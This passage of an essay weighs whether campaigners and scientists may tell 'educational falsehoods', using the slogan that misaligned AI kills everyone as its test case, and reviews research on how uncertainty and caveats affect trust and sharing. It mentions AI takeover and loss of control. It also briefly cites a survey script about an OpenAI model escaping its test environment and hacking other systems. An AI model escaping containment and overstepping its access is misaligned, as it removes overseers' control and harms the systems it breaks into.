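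The philosopher Stephen John defended this kind of dishonesty in a 2018 paper subtitled "against transparency, openness, sincerity, and honesty". According to Lepoutre, John noted that dissenters keep quiet partly because they recognise that the majority's claim meets a high standard of evidence. John also thought that a scientist who deceives people in this way may inform them better than one who is rigidly honest. Lepoutre set out to answer questions John had left open: how falsehoods educate, when scientists may use them, and whether they are compatible with personal autonomy and democracy.

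The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that scientists should publish their disagreements and start a public discussion of them. Lepoutre agrees that an honest explanation is better wherever it works, but he doubts that it works when the subject is complicated, the public knows little about it, time is short and other speakers are spreading confusion. Even philosophers still argue about when disagreement should weaken a belief. Schools celebrate lone dissenters such as Galileo, which may encourage people to doubt any mainstream view that somebody disputes. Climate deniers exploit this by promoting dissenters.

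Others think such exceptions rarely or never arise. Robert Keohane and two colleagues called honesty "intrinsic to science". The philosopher Samuel Director, writing about public health officials, allowed that dishonesty could be permissible in principle but thought the right conditions "exceedingly rare". Lepoutre replies that urgent, poorly understood issues surrounded by disinformation are common, with climate change as the obvious case.

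John is right that the circumstances are common, but they only make honesty harder. To show that a falsehood is necessary, someone has to look for a short true statement and fail to find one. His observation suggests one for the panel. If the dissenter accepts that the evidence meets a high standard, the panel can say, "We all agree that the evidence for this estimate is strong, though one of us expects a different figure." Hostile commentators would quote the second half of that sentence, but they could do more damage with a leaked email showing that the panel had hidden the disagreement.

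### Masks

Lepoutre contrasts the educational falsehoods he discusses with statements by Anthony Fauci, who directed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lepoutre says that in the early months Fauci deliberately played down how well masks worked, and later explained that he did so partly to prevent a shortage among health workers. The physician Vinay Prasad responded that scientists must always tell the public the scientific truth, and Pamuk wrote that they should refrain from "noble lies; all lies, really". Lepoutre shares their unease about Fauci but thinks the rule they drew from his case is too broad.

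On Lepoutre's reading, Fauci's statements did not educate anyone. A woman who cared most about avoiding the virus would have wrongly concluded that a mask was no use to her, and so would have protected herself less well. The masks she didn't buy were available to hospital staff. That may well have been best for public health, but it served the official's goal and worked against hers. Lepoutre offers this as one interpretation of the case, and Fauci said the shortage was only part of his reason.

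An official in that position could have said that masks were scarce and asked people to leave them for doctors and nurses. Some people would have bought them anyway. If the official feared this, the falsehood was useful because it stopped people from making a choice they would have made if they had known the facts. A campaigner can check her own message the same way by asking whether it helps people decide or prevents a decision she would dislike.

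### Autonomy

Deception can damage a person's autonomy by giving her bad evidence, by leading her to act against her own aims, and by treating her as a tool. Lepoutre thinks an educational falsehood usually helps people pursue their aims. Someone who learns that climate change is real can act on it whatever she values. She might cut her own emissions if she cares about nature, or support geoengineering if she prefers industrial solutions. He thinks the speaker is therefore not using her as a tool, since she might rationally agree in advance to be told such a falsehood. A patient, for example, might agree that her doctor may tell her something false if it will help her make a better-informed decision.

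He concedes that an educational falsehood bypasses people's judgement by presenting something false as true. He considers this a real drawback but says that what people learn can outweigh it.

An uncorrected falsehood is harder to justify telling to adults than to small children. Millum (2024), in *Lying To Our Children*, examines the lies that parents tell, such as that the park is closing or that nobody can replace the batteries in a noisy toy. He thinks a lie can be wrong because of its consequences, because it betrays trust or because it interferes with autonomy, and that autonomy matters less when the listener is a young child. Even so, he concludes that parents' lies to their children are justified less often than people commonly think. Campaigners who address adults cannot use the audience's immaturity as an excuse.

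Lepoutre's defence on autonomy also requires that the false part of the message not affect any decision the listener has to make, which depends on who is listening. He borrows the philosopher Andrew Schroeder's example of a medicine that contains gelatine. A strict vegetarian needs to know this before she decides whether to take it, but most patients don't. A doctor can ask each patient what she cares about, but a speaker with an audience of millions will almost certainly reach some people for whom the detail matters, without knowing who they are. With AI, those people would include anyone weighing a long ban against the diseases that AI might cure.

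### Trust

Pamuk mainly worries that the public will find out about the falsehood and stop believing scientists. Lepoutre accepts that this risk is greatest when he thinks falsehoods are most useful, since hostile opponents will be looking for them. But he thinks the reason for a deception affects how people react to it. A man whose friend lied to arrange a surprise party has less cause for distrust than one whose friend lied to steal his savings.

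Millum gives a similar example. A man about to interview for a job asks a friend whether he looks nervous, and the friend says no. The lie may not betray his trust if he trusts the friend to say what he needs to hear. Millum thinks a betrayal is worse when it shows more ill will, when the relationship is closer, when it forces the deceived person to reconsider more of the relationship, and when the subject matters more to that person. A campaigner who exaggerates to save lives bears her audience no ill will and is a stranger to most of them. But the subject matters a great deal to them, and since they know her only as a source of information, they would have to reconsider everything she had told them.

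Lepoutre also points out that honesty can reduce trust. He cites a 2020 review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice, which found that publicising disagreement between scientists consistently reduced trust, while giving a probability or a range, or admitting a gap in knowledge, tended not to. This supports his argument about the climate panel, where the awkward truth was a disagreement. It gives less support to exaggerating the danger of AI, because the review suggests that a campaigner would lose little trust by giving her own estimate as a probability.

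His last argument is that trust in climate science remains fairly high even though panels have masked disagreement for years. This is weak evidence, as he partly acknowledges. If most people have never noticed the practice, their trust doesn't show how they would react if they learned of it. The experiments on corrections suggest that trust might fall, but none of them tested an educational falsehood.

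### Who checks the speaker?

Lepoutre's conditions require a speaker to judge what the public needs to know, how much harm a false belief will do and whether an honest explanation would fail. Director and the philosopher Sissela Bok doubt that real people can be trusted with such judgements. Lepoutre takes this doubt seriously because, if a falsehood works only while people believe it, the speaker can't publish her reasons for telling it.

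He compares her to politicians who debate a policy in private and then announce their support without explaining why. Many democratic theorists accept this secrecy if there are safeguards, and Pamuk herself doesn't want scientific advisers to publish their internal deliberations. Lepoutre tentatively suggests making scientific panels more diverse, or having a committee compare a panel's public statements with its findings and expose any falsehood that plainly served no proper purpose. The committee could be made up of policy advisers or randomly chosen citizens with some training.

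The comparison with private debates is not quite right. Voters who don't know why a politician backs a policy can still judge the policy itself, whereas people who believe an educational falsehood don't know there is anything to judge. When the committee approves a falsehood, it also has to keep quiet about it, so the public must trust the committee as blindly as it trusted the panel. The committee might still be worth having, because outsiders could notice when a speaker has confused her own interests with the audience's.

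Bok proposed a stricter test in her book *Lying* (1978). A person tempted to lie should first look for a truthful alternative, and then consider whether she could defend the lie publicly to reasonable people, including those she means to deceive. She doesn't have to announce each lie. A police force can ask the public to approve of unmarked cars without revealing which cars they are, and still catch speeding drivers.

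Lepoutre claims that people could rationally agree to educational falsehoods, which implies that his cases could pass such a test. Perhaps the public would agree, but the agreement would do more harm to scientists than to the police. Drivers who know about unmarked cars slow down everywhere, which is what the police want, but people who know that scientists sometimes overstate a consensus have a reason to doubt every consensus, including the real ones.

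### The sentence from the 2023 exchange

The claim "Misaligned AI kills everyone because it doesn't care at all" can be an educational falsehood only if the speaker doesn't believe it. That speaker could use all three of Lepoutre's mechanisms. She simplifies by leaving out conflict, spite and failures of coordination between AIs. She exaggerates if she expects about half of humanity to die. She also gives the AI a single motive, indifference, which everyone has seen in other people.

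It is doubtful that listeners understand more than before. The ozone picture emphasized the fact that explained the damage. For AI, the fact that most needs emphasis is that people could lose control to systems with goals of their own, because this explains both the futures in which people die and those in which they survive at an AI's mercy. Someone who hears the sentence will gather that people failed to stop the AI, but not that losing control would be a disaster even if she lived. The sentence also leaves out what Dai feared most, which was that some of the futures in which people survive could be worse than death.

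A defender could say that the sentence teaches people how urgent the problem is. Lepoutre allows for this, because he thinks people can learn that something is urgent in the light of their own concerns. Someone who used to think of AI as a source of bad essays, and now correctly thinks of it as a threat to her life, has learnt something important. This gain counts in favour of Dai's suggestion, but it has to outweigh a wrong death toll and a possibly wrong cause.

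The sentence does worse on necessity. All four of Lepoutre's circumstances are present, at least as campaigners see them, but during the exchange Christiano gave an honest alternative, "no control over future, 50% you die", that is shorter than the false sentence. The words "no control over future" should discourage the rosy picture of the other 50% that Dai feared, though perhaps not enough. Nobody can say that the honest version fails until somebody tests it. Lepoutre accepts a presumption in favour of honesty, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to use the falsehood.

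No committee checks what AI campaigners tell the public, either. The closest thing to a check in 2023 was Christiano himself, who contradicted the message on a public forum. Another contributor complained that integrity required him to publicly repudiate claims he strongly disagreed with when they came from people linked to his movement, which seemed bad for everyone. Someone replied that allies should do exactly that. But public repudiation also exposes the falsehood, so a campaigner can sustain one only if the allies who know it is false stay silent.

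The sentence isn't justified under Lepoutre's conditions. It might improve some people's understanding, but its defenders haven't shown that it's necessary, and nobody can hold them to account.

### Is a campaigner an educator?

Lepoutre mainly defends educators, who give people what they need to act on their own values. He leaves open whether scientists may also campaign. If they may, he thinks a falsehood that wins support by improving people's understanding is much easier to justify than one that wins it by making their understanding worse.

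A campaigner against human extinction has a better claim to be an educator than most campaigners. Nearly everyone already wants to stay alive and wants their children to, so she doesn't have to persuade anyone to adopt a new value. She may only have to show people that those lives are in danger.

Her claim is weaker when people would have to give something up. Dai feared that listeners might rather gamble on a 50% chance of survival than accept an indefinite halt to AI development. Some might take that gamble because they wrongly assume that survival means living happily, and an educator could correct them. Others might know about the bad futures and still prefer the gamble, because they are old or ill, or have little interest in what happens after they die. If a campaigner tells this second group that death is certain, the falsehood prevents a choice the campaigner thinks is wrong, rather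 than helping them act on their values. On Lepoutre's reading, the false advice about masks did much the same.

A mass audience contains both kinds of people, and they all receive the same false sentence. The campaigner will also be tempted to assume that everyone who disagrees with her is missing a fact. She could test that assumption without a falsehood by giving them the fact and seeing whether they change their minds.

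### What campaigners say about honesty

Some of the people who most want to stop the development of superintelligence reject all tactical dishonesty. Yudkowsky and Soares refuse to hide their fear of extinction behind more acceptable topics, and add that a speaker who seems confused or insincere makes an unpromising ally. They say they watched friends in policy circles warn for years that chatbots could help bioterrorists, without achieving anything that would prevent superintelligence.

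*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023) is much harsher. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two founders of the AI company Conjecture, had met many people who privately wanted progress towards AGI to stop, thought this infeasible, and publicly supported something milder. Often this was a responsible scaling policy, under which a company ties the training of more powerful models to safety measures. Leahy and Alfour count hiding a belief as lying if it predictably misleads people, whatever the motive. They propose a norm against lying publicly about grave matters, and would keep to it even when honesty seems to raise the chance of disaster. In their experience, other people's silence made those who openly called for a stop look like a small minority.

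Readers of Leahy and Alfour's essay objected to the accusation more than to the norm. One commented that hiding a belief may be misleading but isn't what most people call a lie, and that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15. Christiano, whom the essay singled out for his silence, replied that he had never hidden his views and had often said that building AI later and more slowly would lower the risk. Greenblatt called the essay "quite misleading and unnecessarily adversarial" and doubted that the people it criticised held the beliefs it attributed to them, though he agreed that people and companies should state their views on AI risk clearly. Eric Neyman, a colleague of Christiano's, thought that accusing people of bad faith without strong evidence makes discussion almost impossible.

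Alfour partly answers this in *On Lies and Liars*. He defines a lie as "anti-information", which predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. He accepts that some lies are justified, such as lying to a murderer at the door or to strangers who pry into one's private life. For extinction risks, he wants extremely high standards. The essay he was defending attacked people who sound calmer than they are, but his definition also covers exaggeration, and he mentions making things "sound worse than they are" as a way to lie without saying anything technically false.

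Lepoutre could reply that a successful educational falsehood isn't anti-information about the world, because it makes people less wrong overall. It would still be a lie by Alfour's definition, because it misleads people about what the speaker believes. This is serious for a campaign because most people can't assess the arguments about misaligned AI themselves. They rely on what informed people seem to think, and a speaker who overstates her fear gives them misleading evidence.

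Soares took a similar concern seriously in his 2023 exchange with Christiano. He said he doesn't try to argue new audiences into his own near-certainty. In a half-hour talk, he usually aims to convince them that the chance of existential catastrophe within 20 years is above 5%, without hiding that his own view is more extreme. He was also partly persuaded that "I expect everyone to die" could mislead people if he never mentioned that an AI might store their minds and run them again later. He considered adding a footnote to say so, although he didn't think readers would find it very comforting.

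Duncan Sabien, who writes about AI risk for a wide audience, promised in a later forum discussion never to tell people something he knows to be false to lead them to a correct belief. He said that if he ever did anything close to that, he would warn readers at the top that what followed was a lie, and that they might gain a true insight by pretending for a minute that it was true.

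## How can a message be simplified so that it needs no later correction?

In *The Process of Education* (1960), the psychologist Jerome Bruner claimed that teachers can teach any subject to any child, at any stage of development, "in some intellectually honest form". The book summarised the ideas of 35 scholars whom the US National Academy of Sciences had gathered at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in 1959 to discuss better ways of teaching science. According to the education magazine Kappan, none of them was a professional educator.

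According to Serendip Studio, an education website, Bruner thought schools had wasted much time by postponing important subjects as too difficult. He proposed a spiral curriculum, in which pupils return to the same basic ideas in more depth each time until they have the whole theory. If he was right, no teacher ever needs a lie-to-children, because each later lesson only adds to what pupils have already learned. But he called his claim a hypothesis, and it is a very sweeping one.

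The claim conflicts with Duncan and Rivet's defence of inaccurate ideas as stepping stones, which Kastens quoted on the SERC site. Duncan gives two examples in her lecture slides. Middle-school pupils can learn that genes specify the structure of proteins, which is incomplete but explains how a gene can have a visible effect. Younger children, to whom the word "mass" would mean nothing yet, can learn that weight is a property of matter. This is inaccurate, since a stone weighs only a sixth as much on the moon, but it helps them accept that even gases and atoms weigh something.

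The gene lesson only leaves something out, so Bruner would not have objected to it. The weight lesson is harder to reconcile with his claim, but a child can hold a false idea without her teacher ever stating it. "Here on Earth, even air weighs something" is true and makes the same point about gases. The child may still conclude that a stone would weigh the same anywhere, and a later teacher will have to correct that. Duncan and Rivet give the first teacher a good reason to leave that conclusion uncorrected for a few years, but a much weaker reason to assert it herself.

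Their defence also depends on research into how pupils move from one idea to the next, and on lessons designed to help them do it. Campaigners have no such research or lessons for "misaligned AI kills everyone because it doesn't care at all", so they would do better to look for Bruner's honest form. The versions below are for a speaker who shares Christiano's 2023 view that a misaligned AI has about a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that indifference is only one of several possible reasons. Yudkowsky or Soares would need different words.

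### Leave out the false part

The simplest rewrite drops the claims the speaker doesn't believe: "We could permanently lose control of a misaligned AI, and it could kill us all."

Someone who hears nothing more will believe that people could lose control of AI and die as a result, which is true as far as the campaigner knows. A later teacher would add how likely this is, what might cause it and what might happen to any survivors, without having to take back anything the campaigner said.

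She might still have to correct something the listener added. Haan worried that his students filled the gaps in a true account of the atom with private pictures, and people have plenty of pictures of dangerous AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports how groups of conservative and liberal Americans responded to scripts about AI risk in July and August 2026. One script described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Participants brought up *2001*, *Terminator* and *I, Robot*. The script's own mention of science fiction and Hollywood may have prompted this, but a listener who isn't told why an AI would kill people could easily imagine that it hates them.

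The slightly longer sentence "It could kill us all without hating anyone" keeps the useful part of the original, that the danger doesn't require malice, without claiming that indifference is the cause. A speaker could also make the claim conditional, as Soares did in *But why would the AI kill us?*. Even Greenblatt roughly accepts that "an AI that didn't care about us at all would probably kill us all", but many listeners would forget the condition.

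The word "could" is a bigger problem. People use it for remote dangers, such as a meteorite that could kill someone on her way to work, as well as for likely ones, so a listener may come away much calmer than the speaker is.

### Say that it is a simplification

Knuth put his warning in a preface, many pages before the rules it applied to. In a short message, the warning can come right after the claim: "The simple version is that misaligned AI kills everyone because it doesn't care about people at all. In fact, it might spare them, or kill them for other reasons."

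A person who hears only this message will believe that death through indifference is a serious possibility and that the full story is more complicated. A later teacher would add the odds and the other reasons. She would need to correct only listeners who had forgotten the message's second sentence, as some would. In research on continued influence, even people who received a detailed warning beforehand still relied somewhat on false information.

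A specific warning requires a second sentence and is longer than "This is a simplification," but it shows the audience which part to doubt. Sussman's substitution model justified the extra sentence because his students could use the model to predict what a program would do. The sentence about AI explains so little that a speaker who has listed its faults might as well leave it out.

Campaigners may also fear that admitting a weakness will make people trust them less. The closest experiments test admitting uncertainty, which is slightly different, and most of the results are reassuring. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source, either across all of them or in the seven without major design flaws. However, most of the 28 used made-up situations with no real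 speaker, so they are weak evidence of how followers would treat a campaigner they already know.

Some kinds of uncertainty do slightly more harm than others. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting disagreement among scientists had a negative effect of 0.12. Both effects are tiny. According to Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*, people trusted a source less when it said vaguely that a figure could be higher or lower, but not when it expressed the uncertainty in numbers.

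These results favour "I think there's about a 50% chance" over both "it could happen" and "experts disagree". The words "I think" also keep the statement honest, because a campaigner who gives a number as her own opinion, unlike Lepoutre's climate panel, implies nothing about what anyone else thinks.

A speaker who discloses uncertainty can keep people's trust and still persuade fewer of them. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports parallel trials in Norway and the United States, in which people read the results of a study on whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. Participants who also read how uncertain the results were became less likely to say they would wear glasses during a surge in cases. This is a sensible response to weak evidence, and anyone who wants to inform people should accept it, though a campaigner who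 wants signatures may find that harder.

Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, expected people to trust a source less for admitting uncertainty when the evidence supported what they already believed. If they are right, a campaigner's supporters would like her caveats least.

### Publish in layers

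The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, published its 2021 report on the physical science at several levels of detail. The full report has more than 2,000 pages. It comes with a technical summary and a summary for policymakers of about 30 pages, which governments approved line by line. Statements in the shorter summary are followed by references to the relevant chapter sections.

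On sea level, the short summary gives a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 if emissions are very high. It adds that scientists can't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because they don't know enough about how ice sheets behave. The chapters explain the ice sheets in more detail without contradicting the summary, so a minister who reads only the summary knows less than a glaciologist but has nothing to unlearn.

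The same method gives this message about AI: "If a misaligned AI takes over, I think there's about a 50% chance that it kills everyone. My reasons and the main objections are on the linked page."

Someone who never opens the page will believe that at least one informed person puts the chance at about 50%, but she won't know why. A later teacher would add the reasons and other people's estimates, and would need to correct her only if she had taken one person's estimate for an established fact.

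A layered message takes a lot of work, since someone has to write the lower layers and keep all the layers consistent. Few people will read past the top layer, so it must be true on its own. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't quite meet this condition, because one of its pages expresses less certainty than the title.

### Return to the same audience

Bruner's spiral curriculum works because the same children come back the next year. A campaigner can copy this by sending each refinement through the same channel as the first message, and by promising at the start to do so: "If a misaligned AI takes over, I currently think there's about a 50% chance that it kills everyone. I'll post a new estimate here every January."

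A person who hears nothing further will believe that the speaker's estimate was 50% at the time and may have changed since. A later teacher would add the reasons and replace the number with a newer one. The listener should accept this easily because she was expecting it. Forecasters have particular reason to tell listeners to expect revisions, as the AI Futures Project's dates moved later and then earlier again within two years.

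Experiments support admitting uncertainty in a message that may later be revised. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a 2025 review, describes a study by Batteux and colleagues in which people learnt that COVID-19 vaccines worked less well than a government representative had said. Trust in the representative generally fell, but less among people whose first message had conveyed some uncertainty. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read an invented statement by a health authority that a new vaccine was not linked to inflammation of the heart muscle. They also concluded that admitting uncertainty protects against a loss of trust when findings change.

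It also helps if the original speaker makes the admission. According to Torres Vera's *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, a 2022 paper by Chelsea Ratcliff and Rebekah Wicke found that readers thought researchers more objective when they disclosed the uncertainty in their own work, but trusted a study less when outside scientists pointed it out. A campaigner who leaves the qualifications to her critics may therefore lose more trust than one who states them herself.

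Correcting a simplified message later depends on reaching the same people again. A newsletter or a course has a list of names, but a video site may not show the correction to everyone who watched the original video, and people who heard the message from a friend aren't on any list.

A campaign can't fix a false first message by returning to the audience with a refinement, because some of the false claim's influence would probably survive even a correction that reached them. If the first message was true, people who miss the refinement have an old estimate, but nobody has deceived them.

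### Do qualified messages travel?

One objection to all four methods is that people share slogans and ignore careful sentences, so a true message may reach nobody.

In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether tweets about scientific findings are shared less when they sound uncertain. They used a language model to score the uncertainty of about 2.2 million tweets on a seven-point scale. A tweet that was one standard deviation more uncertain than the same person's other tweets got about 4% fewer retweets. People whose tweets were generally one standard deviation more uncertain than other people's got about 10% fewer.

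Those figures come from observation, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 292 people. They had ChatGPT write a certain and an uncertain version of each of ten tweets. People were 0.22 standard deviations less willing to share the uncertain versions and trusted them 0.39 standard deviations less. But the wording was extreme, and the experiment didn't test a plain sentence with a number in it. One original tweet said that a probiotic "may increase" the absorption of amino acids. The certain version said a study "unequivocally demonstrates" the effect, and the uncertain version said the probiotic "might potentially" have it.

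The objection is therefore correct, but the loss of retweets looks small. For the same user, each extra point of uncertainty went with 10% fewer retweets. The most certain and most uncertain of the sample tweets that Stavrova and colleagues print are 3.2 points apart, which would mean about 29% fewer retweets (1 − 0.9^3.2). Length doesn't seem to be the problem, since each extra word went with about 2% more retweets.

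Suppose the false message reaches a million people and a heavily qualified one reaches 29% fewer.

| First message | People who hear it | People left with a known falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| False, with a correction behind a link | 1,000,000 | 987,500 |
| True and heavily qualified | 710,000 | 0 |

The first row uses the earlier estimate that 1.25% of an audience would read the correction. In the second, a loss of retweets counts as an equal loss of audience, and tweets about probiotics may be a poor guide to warnings about extinction. Even so, the qualified message could lose far more of its audience and still leave more people with a true account than the false message and its correction would. The 290,000 people the qualified message fails to reach matter more to a campaigner who mainly wants to cause alarm.

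Warnings with a probability attached can attract attention. According to Axios, Coxon's warning became "vastly more explosive" when Hubinger backed it and gave a probability of over 10%. Hubinger's job at Anthropic may have mattered more than his wording, though. Christiano's warning about superintelligence in the same week was only 25 words long, including its conditions.

A number can also reassure people. A small 2024 survey, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or severe disempowerment, before and after they read such an argument. The argument from expert opinion did worst. One reader pointed out that it implied a risk of about 5%, which would lower the estimate of anyone who started higher. The median initial estimate was 11%, so "50%" would probably alarm most of these people, while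 "10%" might reassure about half of them.

Including counterarguments may weaken a message more. In the first round of that survey, which included them with each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. In the main round, which left them out, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. The survey was casual, and its results are hard to interpret. Participants found a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music, more compelling than most of the real ones.

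*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a two-sided conversation and questions. Among the 89 people who answered surveys before and after, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. This suggests that an audience can hear both sides and leave more concerned, but these people had chosen to attend and were already worried, so the result may not apply to strangers who see a post.

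Engagious offers some evidence about less committed audiences. Its first script supported the warnings of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction and told the Hugging Face story instead. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no figure. Because it made both changes at once, the story may account for the whole effect, but the admission evidently didn't stop the script from persuading people. In the first round, Engagious also found that people supported six proposed policies, including government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. A campaigner who wants those policies would therefore gain little by exaggerating the death toll.
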